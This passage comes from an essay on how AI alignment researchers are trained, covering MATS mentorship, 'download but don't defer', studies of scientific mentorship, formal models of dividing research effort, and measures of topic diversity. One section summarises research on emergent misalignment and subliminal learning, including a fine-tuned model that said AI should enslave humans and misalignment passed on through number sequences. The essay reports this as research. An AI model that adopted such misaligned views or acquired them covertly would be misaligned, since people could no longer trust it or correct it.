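People also disagree about whether taste has to come from inside the field. Nanda warns that taste from other fields often translates poorly, but Anthropic is recruiting professors, founders and senior engineers for its residency partly because they often already excel at framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing. Many of its own senior researchers started out as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. If Anthropic is right, alignment could get some of its judgement from other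 fields. Researchers can also write some of it down. Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, compiled *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* from advice he had given others or used himself.

Trainees' own reports are modestly encouraging. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues asked scholars how much they had improved on a ten-point scale. The average gain was 1.93 points for breadth of knowledge, 1.53 for depth of technical skill and 1.35 for research taste. This order fits Nanda's account, since taste has the slowest feedback. Mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme for 38% of scholars. Without MATS, 24% would most likely have done alignment research alone and 13% with a mentor. But the survey had no comparison group, and people with poor research taste are badly placed to judge whether their taste has improved.

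### "Download but don't defer"

In 2023, critics accused programmes like MATS of growing the field too fast and filling it with people who were naive or too deferential. Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, replied on the programme's behalf in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023). In the post and its comments, he described two ways training can fail.

The first failure is that nobody learns what the experts have learned, so as the field grows, it fills with naive and overconfident opinions. This maximizes exploration, but Kidd suspected that it wouldn't produce much originality, because novices working separately might all make the same basic mistakes. The remedy is to select people who can absorb their mentors' understanding of the field, and to encourage them to do so.

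The second failure occurs when programmes apply this remedy too well. Everyone absorbs the mentors' understanding and nobody questions it, so the field gets stuck in its existing ways of thinking. Programmes then also need to make trainees examine their assumptions and argue with their peers.

MATS summarized this as "download but don't defer". The forum writer TsviBT (2023) argues in *Dangers of deference* that an opinion someone has simply adopted is a poor guide to action because it lacks the detailed thinking that produced it. Suppose a mentor thinks small models are good stand-ins for large ones when studying some behaviour, because three experiments gave the same result at every size. A trainee who has learned this reasoning will reconsider the view if a fourth experiment comes out differently, while one who has deferred may not realize that the fourth experiment matters.

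MATS tried to act on the slogan in several ways. One month into the in-person phase, it required each scholar to submit a research plan describing the threat they were targeting, how the project would help, and what they would produce and when. Scholars usually shared an office with their own stream, but staff tried to mix streams in housing and discussion groups. Seminar speakers held opposing views. Scholars spent far more time with each other than with their mentors, and several switched mentors when their interests diverged.

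These practices are sensible, but Kidd gave no evidence of how well they worked. A scholar can state the mentor's reasons in a plan without having tested them. MATS alumni graded the plans in winter 2023-24 and gave a median score of 76 out of 100. Alumni know what a good plan looks like, but they may share the programme's blind spots.

One commenter thought Kidd was conceding too much to the critics. The commenter argued that naive opinions spread partly because newcomers defer too little and rely on equally inexperienced peers instead of learning from people who know more. Anyone who believes the field is making progress should expect it to have more and more people worth deferring to, at least at first. The commenter wanted more mentors who were willing to teach and fewer who believed that deference is bad.

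Polanyi's account supports the commenter, since an apprentice who demands a reason for every instruction will miss what the master can't explain. Nanda also considers it normal to rely heavily on mentors and established directions early in a career. But it would make sense for newcomers to defer freely to a mentor about how to run an experiment, where mistakes soon show, and argue only about which problems matter.

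### Staying with an agenda long enough

Depth also takes time, and two philosophers of science have given reasons to allow that time. In *The Essential Tension*, which began as a lecture in 1959, Thomas Kuhn argued that science needs both loyalty to a tradition and a willingness to break with it, and that the first makes the second possible. People trained closely in a tradition know exactly what result to expect, so they are the most likely to notice when an experiment gives a different one and to understand that something is wrong. Kuhn added that, strictly speaking, the need to show both qualities at once falls on the professional group more than on any individual. A field could therefore have many traditionalists as long as it also had some rebels.

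Kuhn mostly had mature sciences in mind, where the tradition has earned some trust. Nanda calls mechanistic interpretability pre-paradigmatic, meaning it has no standard method to memorize and apply. In a field like that, an unexpected result may show only that the mentor's expectations were poor.

Imre Lakatos gave the best-known argument for patience in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He described a research programme as a hard core of assumptions that its members agree not to give up, surrounded by a belt of other hypotheses that they adjust when results go against them. Every young programme faces results it can't explain, so scientists who dropped programmes at the first failure would drop the good ones too.

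One of his examples was the chemist William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute this. A century later, scientists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, and that each isotope's mass is close to a whole number.

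Lakatos made this protection conditional on progress. In his view, a programme was progressing if the changes its members made led them to predict new facts, and some of those predictions came true. If the changes only explained away failures after the event, the programme was degenerating. He set no deadline for showing progress, so a mentor can always ask for more time.

Lineages could protect the kind of work that Wentworth thinks the field loses. If his Alice had belonged to a lineage devoted to her problem, she would have left a record of her failed attempts for a successor to build on. MATS gives a similar reason for its residency of up to two years, saying that some foundational problems, such as overseeing AI systems whose work is beyond human review, often take years of sustained work. A lineage built from twelve-week projects doesn't offer this protection unless someone also funds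 slow work.

### What studies of scientific mentorship found

Several teams have used records of who trained whom, but nobody has randomly assigned a large number of scientists to mentors and followed their whole careers. *The role of mentorship in protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) covers about 7,000 mathematicians who earned doctorates between 1900 and 1960. It counts how many students each mathematician went on to train, which correlated with other measures of academic success.

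Mathematicians whose own mentors trained few students went on to train 37% more students than expected. Among those whose mentors trained many, students from the first third of the mentor's career later trained 29% more than expected, while those from the last third trained 31% fewer. This may be because busy, established mentors have less time for each student, although the records don't measure how much attention students got. If so, adding trainees to the most prominent mentors' streams could make apprenticeship less valuable.

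*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard et al., 2018) examined 18,856 researchers in the biomedical sciences, especially neuroscience, who had trained under both a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. The postdoctoral mentor mattered more than the doctoral mentor to their later success in academia. Researchers were also more likely to succeed if their two mentors had different expertise and they combined the two in their own work. This pattern held for at least 40 years. It supports mentoring, but it favours passing through two lineages over staying in one. Part of the reason may be that people who can combine two fields are unusually able.

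The largest of the three studies is Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*. It covers nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published about 1.17 million papers between 1960 and 2017. It compares the protégés of mentors who later won a prize with those of mentors who had similar records but won none. Because the training came before the prize, the prize's prestige could not have attracted better students. Protégés of the future prizewinners were two to four times as likely as the comparison group to win a prize themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field.

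This is the best evidence that mentors pass on something that doesn't show up in their publication records, but it isn't proof. Students may have recognized the more gifted mentors before any prize committee did, and a well-connected mentor can help a former student get nominated.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi also found that the most successful protégés studied original topics rather than their mentors' topics, and wrote no more than a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. This weakens the case for lineages as a way to keep agendas going. Whatever these mentors taught seems to have worked on other problems too, which supports apprenticeship but gives little reason to keep apprentices on the same agenda afterwards.

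Defenders can reply that prizes reward individuals for originality, while a field also needs people to repeat experiments, build tools and finish what others began. A protégé who does this work may be very useful without winning a prize. The scientists in the study had also usually spent years on a mentor's problems before leaving those problems behind. A MATS fellow who moves on after twelve weeks may have learned much less.

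### From out-of-context reasoning to subliminal learning

The work of Owain Evans, who leads the research group Truthful AI in Berkeley, is a good example of alignment research that builds on earlier work. Evans is an author of all five papers described here, and each later paper uses ideas or models from the earlier ones.

The line starts with out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws on facts from its training that are not in the prompt. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. When they asked a model to respond as Pangolin, it could answer in German without having seen any examples. This worked only if the training data contained many rewordings of each description, and larger models did better.

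Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, made the task harder by scattering the evidence. They trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and it could then identify the city as Paris. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, tested whether models could describe their own training in the same way. A model trained to write insecure code, with no description of what it was doing, described its code as insecure.

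Some of these models also behaved oddly in other ways, which the team investigated in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. This control suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered, and that the insecure code alone did not cause the effect. Dung and Mai later included this kind of spread of misalignment beyond the training task among their seven conditions that could defeat alignment techniques.

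Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) then discovered subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, even though the sequences contained no reference to owls. The effect generally required the teacher and student to start from the same underlying model. The team also used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, which they would not have had without the previous paper. Students trained on its numbers also became misaligned.

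Trainees did a large part of this. Alex Cloud and Minh Le, who are listed first on the subliminal learning paper, worked on it as fellows at Anthropic, and their mentors included Evans and the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks. Johannes Treutlein came from another lineage, having trained under Hubinger. Asa Cooper Stickland, who is listed second on the 2023 paper, was mentoring at MATS by that winter. But much of the continuity came from regular collaborators. Jan Betley co-wrote all four of the later papers, and Marks had already worked on *Connecting the Dots*. A long-lived research group could have provided the same continuity without a formal training programme.

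Outsiders could also build on the results. Within months, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), working with Nanda, started from the published result and reproduced emergent misalignment in much smaller open models, using new data such as bad medical advice. Discovering the effect may have depended more on tacit skill, because someone had to look at strange answers from a model built for another purpose and decide that they were not just a bug.

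The main weakness of this example is that it was chosen because it succeeded. Lineages that spent the same years on unproductive ideas have no famous papers. Over 65% of the fellows at Anthropic (at least 130 people) have published work from their fellowship, but the company's call for new applicants names six projects, including subliminal learning. A fairer test would take every stream in an early cohort, including the forgotten ones, and count how many produced something that later researchers still use.

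## Where the two cases part: models of how to divide research effort

A run of successful papers can't show whether the field would have learned more if some of the people who wrote them had worked on something else. That depends on how a research community should divide its effort, which philosophers of science have studied with formal models since 1990. The models describe chemists, doctors and simulated explorers, and nobody built them to study mentoring, but they help identify which facts would make lineages good or bad for a field.

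### Why some people should pursue the less promising idea

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives any one chemist the better chance, so every chemist sensibly uses it. But only model-building could have revealed the structure, so they never find it.

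The community's mistake was to ignore diminishing returns. The hundredth crystallographer adds very little to the chance of success, while the first few model-builders may add a lot. In one version of the model, the chance that a method works when n people use it is

p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is its chance with unlimited people and k is how quickly extra people bring it close to that limit. If N people can choose between two methods, only one of which can work, the best number to put on the first is

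n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

The community should use both methods whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. This condition is more likely to hold if there are many people, the methods respond quickly to effort, or their prospects are similar.

Kitcher applies the same reasoning to continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for this, even if du Toit was being unreasonable. A field can therefore benefit from people who work on ideas that most of their colleagues have good reason to doubt.

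People need some reason to work on the less promising method, and Kitcher suggests ambition. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. As a method becomes crowded, each person's chance of winning falls, so some people switch to the other one. If both methods respond quickly to effort, and one has a 70% chance of working and the other 30%, a community of 100 selfish chemists settles with about 70 on the first and 30 on the second. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, similarly argues that science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first because this helps to spread effort among research programmes in a way that benefits society.

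Ambition probably doesn't work this well in alignment. Kitcher assumes that people can recognize a correct answer, but nobody can yet confirm that an agenda would keep a superhuman system safe. Like Wentworth's Bob, researchers get jobs and grants for results that look good now. Even where the priority rule works, it has a drawback. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the rule systematically discourages people from repeating each other's experiments, and that the case for it depends on strong assumptions about how well findings replicate.

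Kitcher's model also includes something close to a lineage. If a method needs a critical mass of people, one person who switches to it achieves nothing, so a large community can get stuck on the popular method. But if a laboratory head switches and the students follow, the group may be large enough to make the neglected method worthwhile. Kitcher concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a community more flexible. A mentor who takes a whole stream into a neglected area could do the same for alignment, although a mentor who follows fashion will take trainees into areas that are already popular.

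### Dividing a hundred researchers between two agendas

Suppose that 100 researchers can work on two agendas, that exactly one of these is right, and that the first has a 70% chance of being that one. Work on the wrong agenda is worth nothing. If n people working on the right agenda make progress f(n), the field should choose n to maximize

0.7 f(n) + 0.3 f(100 − n).

The answer depends on f. If progress is proportional to the number of people, everyone should work on the first agenda. If it grows with the square root, so that four times as many people get twice as far, the best split satisfies

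0.7/√n = 0.3/√(100 − n).

The ratio of people is then the square of the ratio of probabilities, (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4, which gives about 84 researchers to 16. If progress is logarithmic, so that each doubling of the team adds the same amount, the best split matches the probabilities, at 70 to 30.

| How progress grows | First agenda | Second agenda |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to people | 100 | 0 |
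| With the square root | 84 | 16 |
| With the logarithm | 70 | 30 |
| With the square root, after the first 14 people | 100 | 0 |

The last row adds a minimum team size. Suppose the first 14 people on any agenda are fully occupied with building tools and learning the basics, and only people beyond that number make progress. Starting a second agenda is then slightly worse than keeping everyone on one. If the number were 13, splitting would still be slightly better. A minimum matters less if a team achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size but everyone on it contributes after that. In that case, the field should still split with a minimum of 50. Above 50, 100 people are not enough for two teams.

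In this example, putting everyone on one agenda doesn't lower average progress much. With square-root returns, expected progress is 7.6 under the best split and 7.0 if everyone works on the first agenda, which is 8% less. An even split does about as badly, at 7.1. But the field with one agenda has a 30% chance of making no progress at all. People who think that outcome would be a catastrophe should care about more than average progress, and the logarithmic version comes closer to their view because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Even if we use log(1 + n), which is zero when nobody works on the right agenda, the best split stays at about 70 to 30.

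Somebody still has to estimate the 70%, which the MATS advisors' ratings weren't designed to do.

### When sharing results ends a search too early

Researchers also revise their estimates as results come in, and they mainly get results about whatever they are working on. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) uses an example of four medical researchers to show how this can go wrong. An old treatment is well understood, and a new one may be better or worse. The researchers put the chance that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

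Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests go slightly against it. Each result had a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. If all four researchers see both results and update correctly, their estimates of the probability that it is better fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now think the new treatment is probably worse, so they never test it again. The chance of two misleading results is 0.4², or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, their estimate would have been about 0.56, and they would have run another test.

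Zollman then simulated larger groups. The researchers start with random beliefs and, in each round, do the following:

1. try the treatment they think is better;
2. look at their own results and those of the people they are linked to;
3. update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability.

The simulation stops when everyone has given up on the new treatment or everyone is almost certain that it is better. Zollman compared three networks. In the cycle, researchers see only the results of their two neighbours. The wheel adds one person linked to everybody, and in the complete network everyone sees all the results. Researchers in the cycle found the better treatment most often and those in the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. In a network with few links, unlucky results mislead a few people while others carry on testing.

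Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, retell a historical example that Zollman used in a follow-up. In the early twentieth century, scientists disagreed about whether acid or bacteria caused stomach ulcers. A 1954 study by Palmer convinced most of them that bacteria could not live in the stomach, but it used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. The acid theory prevailed until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall overturned it in the 1980s. If fewer scientists had heard of Palmer's study, more of them might have kept looking for bacteria. Some philosophers dispute that fast communication was to blame.

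The group needs transient diversity, meaning that people disagree long enough to test the options properly and then settle on the best one. Either limited communication or stubbornness can produce it, but Zollman found that a group with both can take so long to agree that it effectively never does.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that sparse networks help only when the problem is hard. In Zollman's simulations, the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. With ten researchers, each running 1,000 trials a round, raising the new treatment's success rate to 51% shrank the cycle's advantage over the complete network to less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% the advantage disappeared. Larger groups also benefited less from the cycle. With 100 researchers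 and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network was right 99.12% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds, while the cycle was right every time but took an average of 1,977.

Alignment may well be at the hard end, because few people work on any one question and nobody can run thousands of comparable trials of an agenda. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that withholding results is an odd remedy when good data are already scarce. It would be better to share everything, demand more evidence before dropping an idea, and have some people keep testing options that look worse.

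A lineage could be such a group. Its members talk to each other more than to outsiders, and a stubborn founder can keep them on an unpopular problem. Programmes that mix their trainees, as MATS tries to do, help good ideas spread, but in Zollman's model such mixing also makes it easier for everyone to give up on the same idea at once. Wu and O'Connor suggest that funders could give most of their money to the leading theories and reserve smaller amounts for others, with long-term grants for laboratories that would find it hard to switch. Where experts disagree about what is promising, they suggest a weighted lottery that gives the favoured approaches better odds but still gives the rest a chance. They add that it may be fair to compensate people who take on the less promising work, because those people are less likely to get credit for a discovery.

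### Followers and mavericks

In Zollman's model, researchers choose between two known options. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) instead simulates scientists exploring unknown territory. Each square on a 101-by-101 map represents an approach to a topic, meaning a combination of question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory. The square's height represents the importance of what scientists can learn by using that approach. The map is mostly flat, with two hills. The simulated scientists start on the flat ground and can't see the hills from a distance.

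Weisberg and Muldoon compared three ways of searching. Controls ignore everyone else and try to move uphill. Followers prefer the best neighbouring square that someone has already visited, while mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, taking 80 steps on average. Ten followers never found both, and 200 followers did so in only 12% of runs. Many followers circled on their own trails or got stuck partway up a hill.

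Mavericks also seemed to make followers more productive. After 1,000 steps, 400 followers had explored 17% of the valuable squares. When Weisberg and Muldoon added ten mavericks, the group explored 28% in half the time. They concluded that a good community might have many followers and a few mavericks, provided that being a maverick takes more resources. An analogy to alignment would treat trainees who extend their mentors' projects as followers and founders of new agendas as mavericks.

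Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, showed that the evidence for this is weak. They checked the original code and found errors in two of the three search strategies. On flat ground, for example, the controls stood still 98% of the time. Agents that wandered at random on flat ground and climbed any hill they met found both peaks about 24 times faster than the controls. Simpler agents that walked in a straight line and ignored the hills were about three times faster than the controls.

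| Ten scientists of one kind | Runs that found both peaks | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Controls, as Weisberg and Muldoon coded them | 95% | 6,075 |
| Followers | 0% | none |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 |
| Random walkers | 98.9% | 249 |
| Straight-line walkers | 99.8% | 1,855 |

Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that the random walkers had an advantage partly because they could sense which way was up once they reached a hill. Mavericks are still the fastest in the table, but Alexander and colleagues showed that uniform groups using other strategies can sometimes beat mixed ones. They also found that learning from others on more rugged maps with many hills helps only in particular circumstances, which researchers may have no way of recognizing in advance.

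Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, raises a different objection. Weisberg and Muldoon's results suggest that everyone should be a maverick, so to get a mixed community they had to assume that mavericks cost more. Thoma attributes this to implausible features of their model and offers another, in which having some scientists look for fruitful areas while others explore them fully helps, but only under some conditions. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, also extended the landscape model and found that diversity and learning from others help only when problems are difficult enough. This agrees with what Rosenstock and colleagues found in a quite different kind of model.

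These models therefore support having some people open up new areas while others develop them, but a training programme can't use them to work out how many of each it needs. They also treat following as a fixed habit, whereas a trainee may follow a mentor for a year and then pursue independent research, like the most successful protégés in Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi's study.

### Adding lineages

A short calculation shows how lineages affect the quality of a field's judgement. Suppose M researchers, in L lineages of equal size, each estimate the same thing, such as how likely a safety technique is to keep working on much more capable models. Each estimate has an error with variance σ². The errors of two people in the same lineage have a correlation of ρ_w, and those of two people in different lineages have a correlation of ρ_b. If a funder averages all the estimates, the variance of the remaining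 error is

σ²[1/M + ((M/L − 1)/M)ρ_w + (1 − 1/L)ρ_b].

The part in brackets is the average correlation between one researcher and everyone in the field, including that researcher. Take 100 researchers in five lineages, with ρ_w = 0.8 and ρ_b = 0.1. Each researcher has a correlation of 1 with themselves, 0.8 with 19 others and 0.1 with the remaining 80, so the average is

(1 + 19 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.1)/100 = 0.242.

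Averaging N independent estimates would leave a variance of σ²/N. The 100 researchers are therefore worth 1/0.242, or about 4, independent judgements.

| 100 researchers | Correlation within lineages | Correlation between lineages | Independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five uniform lineages that differ from each other | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Five less uniform lineages | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| Twenty uniform lineages | 0.8 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
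| Five uniform lineages that resemble each other | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| No lineages, but widely shared assumptions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Five uniform lineages that differ from each other provide about twice as many independent judgements as a field without lineages where any two researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.5. So a field can be varied even if the members of each lineage mostly think alike. Adding researchers to the same five lineages hardly helps, as in the earlier example of ten agendas. With 1,000 researchers, the first row would rise only from 4.1 to 4.2.

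Counting agendas would miss this problem. A common measure, the effective number of agendas, is one divided by the sum of their squared shares. If five equal lineages each had their own agenda, this number would be 5 whether ρ_b was 0.1 or 0.5, although the field would have more than twice as many independent judgements at 0.1.

The formula can also account for the benefits of mentoring, because good training should reduce σ², the variance of each person's error. Suppose that without mentors any two researchers would have a correlation of 0.1, which would make 100 of them worth about 9 independent judgements. Sorting them into the five lineages in the first row cuts this to about 4, and mentoring would have to reduce the typical size of a researcher's error by about a third to make up for the loss. But if researchers would have a correlation of 0.5 anyway, because they read the same forums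 and use the same models, lineages that raise the correlation to 0.8 among their own members reduce the number of independent judgements only slightly, and cutting the typical error by about 5% would make up for it.

These correlations are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure. They describe errors rather than opinions, so two researchers who agree because they are both right don't raise the correlation. The table also assumes that a funder takes a simple average of everyone's views, which no funder does. A funder who listened mainly to the largest lineage would have fewer independent judgements than the table suggests.

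### The cruxes

In these examples, variety between lineages matters more than variety within them. Lowering the correlation within five lineages from 0.8 to 0.4 adds about two independent judgements to the original four. Raising the correlation between lineages from 0.1 to 0.5 removes more than half of the original four. Critics therefore need to show that different lineages share the same untested assumptions, and that mentors cause this.

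How long an error does damage depends on how people correct it. In Zollman's simulations, the group loses the better treatment for good only once the last person stops testing it. A mistaken lineage will delay the field for some time, but its errors need not become permanent if its members can tell that they are wrong and are free to say so. If nobody can leave an agenda without losing a mentor's support, the same initial mistake is much worse.

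People who agree about all of this could still disagree about lineages if they differ in how confident they are in the leading agenda. With square-root returns, a 55% chance that the leading agenda is right implies splitting research effort about 60 to 40. A 90% chance implies a split of 99 to 1, which would make such heavy concentration a sensible bet. How confident researchers should be is a separate question, and their disagreements are relevant evidence.

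The returns to depth are hard to estimate from short projects. The case for lineages is strong if an agenda needs a large, experienced team before it yields anything, as in the example where the first 14 people only get it started, and weaker if a few newcomers can make most of the early discoveries. In Kitcher's formula, a larger k means each method needs fewer people before additional people become more useful elsewhere.

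The last crux is time. When Kitcher turns from methods to rival theories, he compares putting everyone on the likelier theory with giving both a fair chance. Dividing the work is better if

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true, and p is the chance that the true one overcomes its problems if enough people work on it. Having everyone on the true theory from the start is worth u₁, and having everyone on the false one loses the same amount. Settling the question after dividing the work is worth u₂. With probabilities of 70% and 30%, and p = 0.8, dividing the work is better than putting everyone on the likelier theory as long as u₂ is more than half of u₁. If the answer comes after the systems it was meant for are already in use, u₂ may be much lower than that. But a field with little time also has less chance to recover from putting everyone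 on the wrong agenda.

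## How varied mentored research is, and whether mentors are the cause

Most available figures on mentored research describe its topics. The critics' case depends on researchers sharing assumptions, which are harder to count, but topics are a reasonable place to start.

### The mix of topics in one cohort

MATS sorted applicants, mentors and scholars for Winter 2024-25 into five tracks. One track, "Agency", covers work on how ideal agents behave and interact, including agent foundations, cooperative AI and value learning.

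| Track | Mentor applicants | Accepted mentors | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 24 (31%) |
| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 18 (23%) |
| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 17 (22%) |
| Agency | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 10 (13%) |
| Governance | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 8 (10%) |
| Effective number | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.4 |

The last row treats each track as one agenda. For scholars, the calculation is

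77² / (24² + 18² + 17² + 10² + 8²) = 5,929 / 1,353 ≈ 4.4.

With five tracks, the number can't go above 5. If you pick a scholar at random and then pick again from the whole cohort, the chance that both picks come from the same track is 1/4.4, or about 23%. In a perfectly even cohort, it would be 20%. By this measure, the scholars' research was almost as varied as it could be.

Selection changed the mix of research areas more than these totals show. MATS accepted 7 of the 24 interpretability applicants (29%) and 31 of the other 62 (50%). A difference this large can arise by chance with such small numbers, but MATS says it deliberately reduced the share of interpretability and increased the shares of evaluations and of oversight and control.

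It did so because interpretability had dominated an earlier cohort. Rocket and colleagues report that 52% of scholars' presentations in winter 2023-24 featured interpretability. If each presentation had belonged to just one of the same five tracks, the effective number of tracks would have been at most about 3, even if the rest had been spread evenly over the other four. Rocket and colleagues planned to reduce this dominance and to set up an advisory board for choosing mentors.

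This is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' case. Half of the advisors worked on some kind of interpretability, yet interpretability applicants had the lowest acceptance rate of any track. The staff saw that one area had grown too large and shrank it within about a year. But the areas MATS expanded, evaluations and oversight and control, then had a combined 53% of the scholars. A programme can correct one concentration and create another, particularly if the people choosing the new mix agree about what is urgent.

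Differences in stream size raised interpretability's share again, from 18% of mentors to 23% of scholars. Interpretability mentors took an average of 2.6 scholars each, compared with 1.3 for governance mentors.

### What the labels hide

The effective number depends heavily on which categories are used. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks for Winter 2027: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and a track for founders and field-builders. MATS has used these seven since the autumn, when it added the last two. Oversight, control and interpretability now belong to the empirical track, and most work on evaluations would probably go there too. Under these labels, the Winter 2024-25 cohort would have had roughly 59 scholars in empirical research, 10 in theory and 8 in governance. For the same research,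 its effective number would have been 1.6 instead of 4.4.

Finer labels have the opposite effect. If we split the 18 interpretability scholars evenly between two agendas and the 10 agency scholars evenly among four, the number rises from 4.4 to 5.3.

There is a good case for splitting interpretability into more than one track. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that their team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks to the problem-first approach that Nanda also takes with trainees. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists this pragmatic approach as a separate agenda, with its own account of how success would help: researchers would use fairly simple tools to build monitors for dangers such as hidden goals. A count that treats interpretability as a single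 track would not show the team's change of agenda.

Tags have a different problem, because one project can count toward several themes while depending on a single assumption. SPAR, which also pairs trainees with mentors, listed 137 projects for spring 2026 and tagged them by theme. In one of them, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, planned to look for internal signs of deception and power-seeking in a model and use them to stop it before it acts. SPAR tagged the project as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, but it would fail under all three tags if harmful intentions left no recognizable trace inside a model.

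Garg's survey sorts projects by theme and gives a broader view than one programme's tracks. Garg aptly compares each project to a bet and asks what the full set of bets looks like. But a list of projects doesn't show which ones would fail together. Projects on control, evaluations and interpretability, for example, may all rely on today's models being good stand-ins for much more capable ones.

Finding such overlaps would require listing the assumptions each project depends on, as Dung and Mai did for seven alignment techniques, and then counting how many projects would fail if a given assumption were false. The research plans that MATS has required from scholars would be a good source for this.

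The newest cohorts have more mentors, which could mean more agendas. MATS planned for 1.2 fellows per mentor in Summer 2026, compared with 2.0 in Winter 2024-25. But many of these mentors work in groups, such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* describes a single stream covering scalable oversight, control, interpretability, robustness and security. One employer can therefore offer almost as many technical topics as the whole Winter 2024-25 cohort. Its mentors probably disagree about many things, but they use the same company's models and have the same managers, so their topics may vary more than their assumptions.

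### Who moves and who works together

Lineages would be less worrying if trainees often passed through several of them. LinkedIn profiles are partial evidence of how often this happens. Of 647 people who list at least one of nine AI safety and governance fellowships, 21.5% list another fellowship. Among the 218 MATS participants, 15.1% had done a fellowship before MATS and 6.9% did one afterwards.

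People who moved between programmes mostly stayed within either technical or governance work. The most common moves to or from MATS involved other technical programmes: SPAR (13 people), AI Safety Camp (9) and ARENA (7). The GovAI fellowship had equally strong links with three other governance programmes.

The profiles show that few trainees attend several fellowships, but they can't show how many trainees learn to see the field in only one way. They cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people often leave less competitive programmes off their profiles. More importantly, changing fellowships is different from changing lineages. About 10% of each MATS cohort has been through MATS before, possibly under a different mentor, while mentors in two separate programmes may come from the same team. Most people also learn from colleagues in their later jobs.

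Co-authorship is a more direct sign of who influences whom. The 83.1% homophily in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* is a share of co-authorship links. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller took these links from 6,442 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords to classify the authors as working on safety, ethics or both.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. This is weak evidence that the connection is fragile, because the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration arises because a few people have a great many co-authors. The distance between authors is more informative, and it shows a real but moderate gap between the fields: only 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author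 were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

None of this measures variety within safety research. The study also leaves out preprints, and its author network excludes anyone with only one paper in the sample, which removes 78% of authors and probably most recent trainees. Still, its method would work well for studying lineages. Someone could label safety researchers by who trained them, count how many co-authorships stay within a lineage, and compare that with the count under random labels. If the two were similar, lineages would be much less closed than critics fear.

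### What newcomers would do without mentors

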